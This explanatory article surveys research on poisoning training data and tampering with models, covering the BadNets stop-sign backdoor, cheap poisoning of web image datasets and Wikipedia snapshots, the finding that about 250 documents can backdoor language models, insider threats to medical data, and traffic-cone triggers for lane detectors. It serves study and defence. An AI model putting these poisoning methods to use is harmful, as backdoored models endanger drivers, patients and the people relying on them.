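# Poisoned training data and model tampering in autonomous vehicles, medicine and surveillance

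## What are data poisoning and model tampering?

In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately adds, changes or removes training data, the examples from which a machine-learning model learns, so that the model misbehaves. In model tampering, the attacker changes the trained model directly, by altering the numbers that make it up, the file that stores it or the memory in which it runs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when the target was a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008, and researchers have since poisoned models for images, language, medical tables and much else.

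The terminology is still unsettled. NIST calls tampering "model poisoning", but *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses that term for any attack that alters the training procedure. According to the review, some researchers use "stealthiness" to mean that the poison is hard to detect, and others use it to mean that there is little of it.

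### How a model learns, and what a test can show

Developers train a program to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs without writing a rule about red octagons. They collect photographs, label each one correctly, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the model until its answers mostly match the labels.

A neural network that classifies images takes in a photograph as a long list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces a probability for every class, and the most probable class is the answer. During training, a loss function measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the total loss. A large image network has millions of weights, and an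 engineer can learn almost nothing about what the network will do by reading them.

Many developers avoid most of this work by fine-tuning, which means further training somebody else's model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Hospitals that cannot pool patient records may use federated learning, in which each hospital keeps its data private, trains locally and shares only updates to a common model. Both methods require trust in whoever supplied the starting model or the updates.

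To check whether training worked, the developer holds back some labelled examples as a test set and counts how many the model gets right. The share it gets right on ordinary inputs is called its clean accuracy. This is a fair estimate of performance on inputs like those in the test set, but it doesn't measure performance on other kinds of input. Suppose two networks behave identically, except that one reads any stop sign bearing a yellow square as a speed limit sign. If none of the 2,000 test photographs shows such a stop sign, both networks get the same score. Testing them on more photographs from the same roads would not reveal the difference unless some of those photographs showed one.

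The problem can be worse if the developer splits the data into training and test sets after collecting it. Poisoned pictures may then end up in the test set with the attacker's false labels, and repeating those labels raises the model's test score.

### What the attacker may want

Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning, because the aim is to make the system unusable. In the 2008 spam attack, researchers wrote "spam" messages stuffed with words from legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on them began to reject good messages. Vassilev and colleagues point out that such an attack usually shows up in ordinary performance figures, because the damage has to be large to be useful. Modern networks are also difficult to attack this way. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) reports that attackers who have only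 the training data, without knowledge of the model and its training procedure, often fail to degrade deep networks at all.

A narrower aim is to cause errors on chosen cases, such as one particular face or file. *Witches' Brew* (2020) describes an attacker who picks the target beforehand and can alter some training data, but cannot change the input when the model is in use. If the attacker controls the labels, a handful of mislabeled examples resembling the target may be enough. Clean-label poisoning is harder because every poisoned example must carry a label that looks correct to a human inspector. A deep network is flexible enough to bend its decision boundary around a single target and leave everything else in place. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) compares this to gerrymandering and notes that such models behave normally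 on validation data.

The aim that has drawn the most attention is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a sticker or a pair of glasses. A backdoor takes more work, because somebody has to corrupt the training and later place the trigger in the input. However, the attacker does not need to know in advance which input will matter, because a trigger such as a sticker can be placed on any stop sign.

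Researchers judge a backdoor mainly by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. They consider this together with the model's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The poisoning rate, the share of the training data the attacker controls, indicates how much access the attack requires.

### The attacker's problem in mathematical form

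Write D for the clean training data and P for the poisoned examples. Let f(x; w) be the model's output for input x when its weights are w, and let L be the loss. The victim, who does not know about P, trains on everything and obtains the weights that make the total loss smallest:

w*(P) = argmin over w of Σ L(f(x; w), y), summed over all (x, y) in D ∪ P

The attacker may add at most n examples, and chooses P to minimise

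Σ L(f(x; w*(P)), y) + Σ L(f(x + t; w*(P)), y′)

where both sums run over a sample of ordinary inputs that the attacker holds, t is the trigger, and y′ is the output that the attacker wants. When the first sum is small, the model keeps its clean accuracy. When the second is small, the trigger works.

This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation with another optimisation inside it, and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) shows that the other aims of poisoning can be written in the same form. To degrade the model generally, the attacker drops the second sum and tries to make the first one large. To cause errors on chosen cases, the attacker keeps both sums, removes the trigger and takes the second sum over those cases only.

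This problem is hard to solve exactly. Every candidate P changes the weights, so an exact method would have to train a new model for each one, and even honest developers cannot train a deep network to a provable optimum. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), the early attacks on simpler models needed an exact solution of the inner problem. For deep networks, researchers turned to approximations. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes one called back-gradient descent, which estimates effective poison without solving the inner problem explicitly.

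An attacker can plant a backdoor without any optimisation, by pasting the trigger onto some training images and giving them the label y′. The trigger is the most reliable clue to the label in those images, so the model learns to use it. This simplicity is probably a large part of why backdoors became such a popular subject.

### BadNets, 2017

The first backdoor of this kind dates from a time when training an image network could take weeks on hardware that few businesses owned. Customers sent their data to a cloud provider for training or downloaded a finished model. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examined what a dishonest provider could do to them. In its scenario, the customer chooses the network's design and tests the returned model on data the provider never sees, rejecting it if the accuracy is too low. The provider controls everything else and can add training examples,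 change labels, adjust the training settings or set weights by hand. This makes the provider a far more powerful attacker than a stranger who can only add a few pictures to a public dataset.

Gu and colleagues' main experiment used a network that finds likely objects in a road scene and then classifies each one. They trained it on 8,612 images of US traffic signs, classed as stop, speed limit or warning signs. They copied training images, placed a mark about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign, and changed the label of marked stop signs to "speed limit". They made a separate model for each of three marks.

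| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest network | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb picture | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower picture | 90.2% | 93.7% |

A customer expecting about 90% accuracy would have had little reason to refuse the yellow-square or flower models. A class-by-class check of the bomb model, however, would have shown that its accuracy on speed-limit signs had fallen from 88.3% to 76.3%.

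In another version, the yellow square caused a random wrong answer instead of a fixed one. That model classified only 1.3% of marked signs correctly, compared with 82.0% for the network without the backdoor, so the square's covering part of the sign explains little of the failure. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The test used one photograph and no car, but it shows that a trigger learned from digitally edited images can also work as a physical object.

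They did not report a poisoning rate for the traffic signs. In a preliminary trial on handwritten digits, the attack worked with 10% of the training set poisoned. Later work has changed estimates of how much poisoned data an attacker needs.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor would survive retraining. They adapted the US model to recognize five classes of Swedish signs, as a customer who downloaded it might. They kept the early layers, which extract visual features, and retrained the final layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. The adapted model scored 74.9% on clean signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a model adapted from a US network without the backdoor. With the trigger present, its accuracy dropped to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other model. The backdoor therefore survived in a weaker form. The original attack could make the network misread a stop sign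 as a speed limit sign nine times in ten, while the adapted model only made more mistakes when the trigger was present.

The cause was in the layers that the customer had kept. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons there that fired only when the trigger was in view, and these still fired in the Swedish model. They then multiplied the weights leading into those neurons before handing over the US model, which is tampering in the strict sense. With a factor of 20, accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below a model without the backdoor. The "25%" in the paper's abstract refers to this strengthened attack. Accuracy on signs without the trigger also fell, to 68.3%, so a customer with a good idea of what to expect might have noticed.

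A customer might have caught the substitution another way, by checking the model's provenance, a verifiable record of where a model or dataset came from and who changed it. Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of ready-made image models, and found 22 linked entries with no checksum, the short code that lets a user confirm that a file is the one its maker published. One model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of its 24 comments mentioned this. The most likely cause is an innocent update, but a malicious update would have produced the same mismatch.

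### Evasion attacks and honest errors

Stickers on stop signs also feature in better-known research on evasion attacks, in which the attacker leaves the model unaltered and manipulates only the input it receives in use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how researchers in 2018 placed specially designed stickers on stop signs and caused a model to read them as speed limits. The researchers had to design the stickers' pattern to exploit weaknesses the model already had. With a backdoor, the attacker creates the weakness and can choose almost any trigger, including an inconspicuous one.

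Making a model less sensitive to small, odd disturbances is a sensible defence against evasion. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to survive it, because neural networks are meant to recognise particular features and respond to them.

Honest errors are a third category, and far more common. Operators take poor ultrasound images, and a model trained on one maker's scanner loses accuracy on another's. The National Academies also describe the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an autonomous Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. No attacker was involved. The car braked late, and its perception system kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object". NIST's taxonomy excludes such flaws. They differ from poisoning in intent, which can't be identified from a model's weights. A mislabelled image has the same effect on training whether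 a tired annotator or a saboteur mislabelled it. Vassilev and colleagues cite a similar result that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

Still, honest errors are easier to manage because nobody has deliberately hidden them. A model that performs poorly on images from a new scanner will do so for many patients, so a hospital that tests it on its own images has a reasonable chance of finding the problem. Someone who plants a backdoor, however, designs it so that the model still passes the usual test.

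Tampering with a film recommender does little harm, but a car that ignores a stop sign can kill someone before anyone can correct it, and a false match in a face-recognition system can lead police to detain a person who has no means of examining the model. In these fields, much of the assurance (the evidence from tests, records or audits that a system is safe and secure enough for its use) rests on measured error rates. An error rate of one in a million is reassuring if the errors occur at random, but it is of little use if an attacker can choose when they occur, in every vehicle or camera that runs a copy of the same model.

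## What does it take to poison a training set?

An attacker needs a way to get altered examples into the training data, and enough of them to change what the model learns. Most research on poisoning assumes the attacker has this access. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a stranger with little money could get it for several large web datasets. There is much less evidence about hospital archives and other private data. The number of altered examples needed has turned out to be smaller than researchers expected, at least for simple backdoors in language models.

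### Public web data

Developers of the largest models train them on more text and images from the public web than anyone can check by hand. Anyone can publish a poisoned web page, but they can't be sure that a developer will collect it. Carlini and colleagues looked for ways an attacker could make sure that poisoned data is collected.

Carlini and colleagues found a way to poison image datasets that exploits how maintainers distribute them. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million image addresses, each with a caption. The maintainers of such lists don't supply the images themselves, for reasons of storage, privacy and copyright. Each user downloads them from the original sites, sometimes years after the maintainers compiled the list. If the content at an address has changed in the meantime, the user trains on something the maintainers never saw. The researchers call this split-view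 poisoning.

Owners only lease a domain name, the part of an address that identifies the site. If they stop paying, anyone else can lease it and choose what every image address on that domain returns, while the dataset's captions stay the same. Carlini and colleagues looked up all the domains in ten datasets in 2022 and later priced the ones for sale. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of it, and at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older collection of photographs of named people. Older datasets contain more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out in August 2022, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000, because some domains had expired while its makers spent nearly a year compiling it.

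To see whether anyone still downloads these datasets from the original addresses, they leased six expired domains from each one, returned an error message to every visitor, and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. (They also searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already done this, and found none.)

They tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, and then training a model to match images with text. They chose images with useful captions on domains that could be bought for a total of $1,000. In 60% of attempts, the model gave a chosen picture the label the attacker wanted. In a second version, they tried to make a filter for sexual or otherwise unsafe images flag a chosen picture, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

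Wikipedia's weakness is the predictable timing of its snapshots, the periodic copies it offers developers because it forbids them to crawl the live site. The software that makes a snapshot goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so somebody who studies the previous snapshot can predict when the next one will reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, so a false edit made at a random time would rarely reach a training set, but one made just before the article is copied stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later. Allowing for timing errors and the speed of reverts, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. The median for the other languages they examined was 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that rate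 limits and bans would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

Some of this has since been fixed. If a maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash (a kind of checksum) for each image, a user's software can discard any image that no longer matches. By 2024 the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, had published hashes. Carlini and colleagues had also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. But three large datasets were released without hashes in 2023, after the first version of their paper.

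The check also rejects a lot of good data, because resizing or re-encoding an image changes its hash. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original. A developer who wants the other 1.8 million has a reason to leave the check off. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed snapshotting articles in random order, or delaying the release of each snapshot so that trusted moderators can correct it first. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that moderators catch from about 50% to 90%. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability.

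Neither remedy helps with general web crawls, which have no trusted earlier copy and no moderators. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied one way into them, the comment sections that many sites leave open to the public. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in several large training sets, and estimated the chance that a comment planted on a random page would end up as training data:

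0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 3.4% of the pages had comments. Of the test comments placed there, 71.9% survived the software that extracts plain text from a page, and 5.5% of those also passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplied together, these rates give about 0.13% of pages. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents (0.067%) in Dolma 3, the training set whose filters the study used.

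Graf and colleagues simulated all of this because posting on real sites could have harmed people. The figure is rough because sites may block automated comments in ways that a stored page doesn't show, and other developers use different filters. They also tried advertisements, which let outsiders place content on other people's pages too, but this failed because the crawler doesn't capture the advertisements' content.

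### People and products that supply data

To poison a hospital's scan archive, an attacker has to supply some of its data or corrupt someone who does. Leasing a domain doesn't give a stranger access to the archive.

Developers often pay outside firms to label images or write example answers. A dishonest worker there controls the labels, which the buyer of an expired domain can't change. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) mention in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that attackers could infiltrate contractors who supply fine-tuning data, and that researchers have studied how practical this is less than they have for web data. It remains unclear how many workers an attacker would need and how often a firm's quality checks would catch them.

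Insiders can poison a training set without breaking in. Abtahi (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts, research coordinators and the people who keep electronic records. All of them add to clinical datasets as part of their ordinary work and would not need access to the model's code. They could tamper only with records they are allowed to handle, but they could remove records as well as add them. Fendley and colleagues found that almost all the research on poisoning language models studies attackers who insert or replace text, and they call for more work on deletion. An insider might prefer deletion because a missing scan leaves no suspicious image to find.

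Products in use can also send data back for training, as spam filters do. Abtahi describes a medical scenario in which an AI scribe adds consultation notes to patient records, and developers later train other models on those records. Attackers send in fake patients with scripted histories, at an estimated cost of $50,000 to $200,000. The article rates confidence in this scenario as low and reports no known precedent. In a cheaper variant, clinicians' ratings of a model's answers go back into its training, and a person with access to the ratings could reward bad advice. In federated learning, a dishonest hospital can similarly send back a corrupted model update.

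Finally, an attacker can train a model and publish it for others to reuse. The four most popular models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, had more than 250 million downloads in total, according to Fendley and colleagues. Like the dishonest provider in BadNets, the publisher doesn't have to get past anyone's data filters. Popular models come from well-known makers, so an unknown publisher would first have to attract users. But an honest maker can also pass on a backdoor by unknowingly training on a poisoned web dataset.

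### 250 documents

Researchers used to state the amount of poisoned data an attack needs mainly as a share of the training set, called the poisoning rate. In 2024, for instance, Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls 0.1% of a language model's training data could plant several kinds of backdoor. If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, it gets harder as models grow, because larger models are usually trained on more text. A common rule is to train a language model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of its parameters (essentially its weights). A model with 13 billion parameters would then need 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million. Few attackers could get that much text into a training set.

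Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether the success of poisoning depends on the proportion of training data that is poisoned. They trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data. For the two smallest sizes, they repeated the runs with half and with double the usual amount of clean text. They trained each of the 24 resulting combinations three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

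Each poisoned document began with an extract from an ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and a long run of random tokens. The attack aimed to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training. They gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of its outputs. Text was already visibly broken when perplexity rose by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

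The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. The last column below shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to reach 0.1%.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
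| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

The poison was about 20 times as concentrated in the smallest model's training data as in the largest's, yet it worked equally well in both models. This is probably because the trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so adding ordinary documents teaches the model almost nothing about what follows the phrase and doesn't counteract the poison. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset some of the dilution.

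At Graf and colleagues' rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wanted 250 planted comments in a training set would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But the figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, whose documents contained long stretches of random tokens, while Graf and colleagues' comments were short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed the gibberish poison but left about two thirds of the false claims. The 250-document attack may therefore be one of the easier ones to filter out.

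### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

The number 250 applies to one attack. Souly and colleagues also tried to make a model switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point, with poison mixed in at rates between 0.1% and 5%. Again, the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on so far predicted success, and the rate made little difference. The poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the original on standard benchmarks.

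Souly and colleagues did need more poisoned examples when they packed many of them into the same batch. Training software processes examples in batches and adjusts the weights once per batch, and they suspect that the model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned data. In an extreme version, they fed Pythia batches made up entirely of poison, starting from three points in its training. Four batches were enough each time, even though the latest starting point came after about four times as much clean data as the earliest. Each batch held 1,024 examples, so four batches contained over 4,000, many times more than 250.

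Fine-tuning takes fewer examples. Here they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to answer harmful requests that carried a trigger and refuse the rest. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 for an 80% chance of success, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. A hundredfold increase in data therefore requires only about four more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit about as well, and this one is unsupported outside the range they tested.

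They repeated the German test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack's success rate passed 80% with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 entries. The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. When they reduced the size of each weight adjustment sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90. An attacker who only supplies data doesn't choose that setting and usually won't know it.

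### What happens in later training

In all these tests, Souly and colleagues measured the backdoor soon after the model was trained on the last of the poisoned data. Commercial models go through much more training before anyone uses them. When the researchers trained Pythia further on clean text, the German backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning and many clean examples followed, the backdoor's success rate dropped to almost zero.

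They also imitated safety training by giving the poisoned models German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and in Pythia the backdoor nearly disappeared. This training targeted the behaviour they had planted, which would be hard for a developer who doesn't know what the attacker wanted. They also cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that gibberish backdoors survived later training, while backdoors for obtaining harmful answers mostly didn't.

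Graf and colleagues reached a similar result in 2026 with a subtler poison. They planted claims that favour one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, in the training data of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. In the largest model, with 0.001% of the training tokens poisoned, the favoured company came out ahead in 63.7% of test comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Instruction tuning, which turns a raw model into an assistant, shrank the gap from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. Larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones. An attacker who poisons web data therefore can't count on much of the effect lasting until release.

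Souly and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their work. They planted simple behaviours in text models and didn't realistically reproduce the full process a company uses to build a product. They don't know whether a more complicated behaviour, such as sabotaging a task only in certain circumstances, would need more examples. They also worked well below the largest scale. By an estimate that Carlini and colleagues quote, a model with 500 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens, roughly 40 times the most that Souly and colleagues used. The number of poisoned examples needed stayed flat as the training data grew about 20-fold, which is encouraging for an attacker but doesn't prove that it would stay flat over a further 40-fold increase.

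### Does clean data dilute the poison?

Graf and colleagues were studying other questions, but their results partly test the idea that the count matters more than the rate. Their model with 65 million parameters was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, and its preference for the favoured company rose by 9.5 points. Their model with 709 million parameters was trained on about 284,000, at a rate of 0.001%, and its preference rose by 11.1 points. Similar counts had similar effects despite the tenfold difference in rate. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models were compared before instruction tuning and model size changed along with the data.

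Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can make poison stronger. In one experiment, they told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a fresh copy of the same model can pick up habits from data that shows no visible trace of them. When they fine-tuned such a copy on these lists alone, it still answered in English. But when they added to the training data 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

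Their explanation uses a simple regression. Suppose the model's tendency to answer in German is

u × (the task is to continue a list of numbers) + v × (the user is Michael)

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. In the poisoned examples both are always true, so training fixes only the sum u + v. The usual pressure towards small weights then favours giving the credit to the task. A request for a short story isn't that task, so the model answers it in English even when Michael asks. The clean lists have the task without the German, which forces u towards zero and leaves v to carry everything. Michael has become a trigger.

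The effect depends on clean examples that closely resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger. Removing the name from the poisoned lists eliminated the effect, and using unrelated clean data weakened it. A minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary, and one of the two models tested could learn the habit from poisoned examples alone, given enough of them. Souly and colleagues had built a similar contrast into their Llama tests, pairing each harmful request that contained the trigger with one that lacked it and that the model refused. That design may explain some of the success of those few dozen examples.

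Clean data can help a defender in other cases. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that mixing it in weakened a fine-tuning attack, as long as the defender had enough trusted data. So a count alone doesn't determine whether an attack will work either. The content of the clean data also matters, and an attacker who doesn't control it can't be sure whether it will help or hinder the attack.

The rate does remain the right measure for an attacker who just wants to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with a varying share ε of random corruption and measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. They found a power law:

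Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Textbook theory gives a reason to expect a = 2. A small amount of poison shifts the weights by an amount proportional to ε. The clean model is at a minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero, so a small shift does damage proportional to its square. Ten times as much clean data would then reduce the damage about a hundredfold. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that weren't whole numbers, and they offer a theory that attributes this to rare, extreme examples in the data. They also found that larger models were more sensitive. For any positive exponent, diluting this kind of poison reduces its effect, but dilution may not weaken a backdoor with a rare trigger at all.

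### Do 100 to 500 samples suffice in health care?

Abtahi applies the idea of a fixed count to medicine, claiming that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI whatever the size of the dataset, with success rates typically 60% or more. In the article's leading example, which it presents as hypothetical, an insider slips 250 altered images into a hospital network's training set of a million, and the resulting radiology model misses early lung cancers in certain demographic groups.

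The claim is reasonable for language models, within the limits described above, but support for it is harder to find for image models. Abtahi cites five references for the whole claim in one sentence, but only one of them in the sentence that presents independence from dataset size as a separate finding. Elsewhere the article groups that reference with work on language models of up to 13 billion parameters, a description that fits Souly and colleagues, who trained no image models. The article cites two other works for the narrower point that small numbers of samples have poisoned medical imaging models. An attack that succeeds with a few hundred images in one dataset doesn't show that the same number would work in a dataset a hundred times larger.

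Some evidence from outside medicine tends to support Abtahi's view. Carlini and colleagues needed to poison 1,000 images out of 400 million. The earlier attacks they built on often needed about 0.01% of the data, or 300 images in a dataset of 3 million. The number of poisoned images therefore only roughly tripled while the dataset grew more than a hundredfold. However, the attackers had different powers in the two cases, and the model learned from captions rather than diagnoses. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, including 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that carried a white patch and the false label "7". The network then misread 9.8% of other digits as sevens when they had the patch. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch, it misread 60.5%. Diluting the poisoned data with clean images therefore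 failed to protect at least one image classifier, though a very simple one.

The lung cancer example has a further difficulty because the trigger, a demographic group, also appears in the clean data. Souly and colleagues used trigger phrases that clean text practically never contains, and Clarke and colleagues' effect depends on a trigger that is absent from the clean data. An archive of a million scans, however, would include many patients from the targeted group with correctly labelled cancers. Each of those scans would train the model to do the opposite of what the insider intended, so adding more of them should weaken the attack. An insider could avoid this problem by using an artificial mark as the trigger, but would then need some way to get the mark onto future patients' scans.

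## What could poisoning do to a self-driving car?

Poisoning could make a self-driving car misjudge where its lane runs, or fail to expect a cyclist, whenever a trigger (an object chosen by the attacker) is in view. Researchers have produced both failures in models trained on public driving data, and one poisoned lane detector steered an unmanned vehicle into roadside trees. An attacker can place a trigger more easily on a road than in a hospital, because anyone can leave a traffic cone beside a road. None of these experiments used a car that the public can buy or ride in, and most of the measurements come from photographs or short recorded clips rather than from driving.

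### From camera to steering

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes the steps between a self-driving car's sensors and its controls. Cameras record images, lidar measures distances with laser pulses, radar measures range and speed, and ultrasonic sensors detect nearby objects. Software filters and synchronises these readings and may combine them into one representation of the surroundings. Perception models then find the lanes, signs, vehicles and people, track them and predict how they will move. A planner uses the results to choose a path, and a controller turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking.

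Neural networks do much of a self-driving car's perception and prediction, and in some designs they also do the planning. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which one learned model takes in camera images, the route and the car's speed, and outputs waypoints, the points the car should pass through next. Poisoned data can affect any stage that learns from data. The conventional controller that steers towards the waypoints doesn't learn, so it can't be poisoned, but it will still follow wrong waypoints.

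The stop-sign backdoor in BadNets was a simple attack on perception, because signs come in classes and the attacker only had to swap one class for another. A lane detector instead outputs a series of points that trace each lane boundary, so the attacker has to make it draw the boundary in the wrong place.

### Two traffic cones

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes the first such attacks. Han and colleagues assume that the attacker works for a company that supplies or annotates photographs for carmakers, and doesn't know which kind of lane detector the customer will train. The trigger is a pair of traffic cones in the next lane, close to the boundary, one upright and the other lying beside it. Cones look harmless on a road, but this arrangement is rare, and Han and colleagues found no example of it in common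 traffic datasets.

They started from TuSimple, a public collection of highway scenes with 3,626 training photographs. They pasted the cones into 20 to 100 of these and redrew the lane boundary to lead into the lane on the left. Then they trained four lane detectors of different designs on the altered dataset. Their main measure was heading error, the angle between the directions of the real lane and the predicted lane. The table gives the average heading error over 50 test photographs containing the cones.

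| Lane detector | No poison | 20 poisoned photographs | 100 poisoned photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° |

On photographs without cones, the poisoned models were about as accurate as the clean ones. Poisoning 20 photographs, 0.6% of the training set, caused most of the damage that poisoning 100 did. But all the models trained on the same 3,626 photographs, so the experiment doesn't show whether 20 would be enough in a larger collection.

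An error of 23° means that the predicted lane leads somewhere else, but not that a car would steer 23° off course, because the angles come from positions in the camera image.

Han and colleagues also state in their introduction that the attack succeeds about 96% of the time with less than 3% of the data poisoned. This figure is hard to check because their tables give heading errors instead. In an appendix, they calculate success rates from the lane points and describe them as very low. They attribute the low rates to the measure, which counts every lane in the picture, although the attack bends only the car's own lane.

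Han and colleagues then put poisoned models into two real vehicles, a Baidu Apollo development car and an unmanned ground vehicle made by Weston Robot, and tested them in a parking area and on an ordinary road. With the cones in place, the ground vehicle's model mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, and the vehicle turned left and hit the trees. This shows that real cones can set off a backdoor learned from edited photographs. The researchers don't say how many runs they made or how many failed, so the test doesn't give a success rate.

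### Hiding the wrong annotation

Anyone who looked at one of those poisoned photographs with its annotation drawn on top would see a lane boundary heading across the road. Han and colleagues therefore built a second version of the attack, a form of clean-label poisoning. Earlier clean-label attacks changed an image slightly so that a model would confuse its class with another. That method doesn't work for lanes, so the second version instead exploits how training software shrinks images.

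TuSimple's photographs measure 1,280 by 720 pixels and must be shrunk for one of the four detectors, which takes images of only 320 by 180, a sixteenth as many pixels. Some common shrinking methods calculate each pixel of the small picture from a few pixels of the large one and ignore the rest. An attacker who alters only the pixels the method uses can leave the large picture looking almost the same while the small one shows a different scene. An inspector sees a road bending right, with no cones and a correct annotation. After shrinking, the picture shows a road bending left, with cones, but the annotation is still for a right-hand bend. The model learns to link the cones with the wrong direction.

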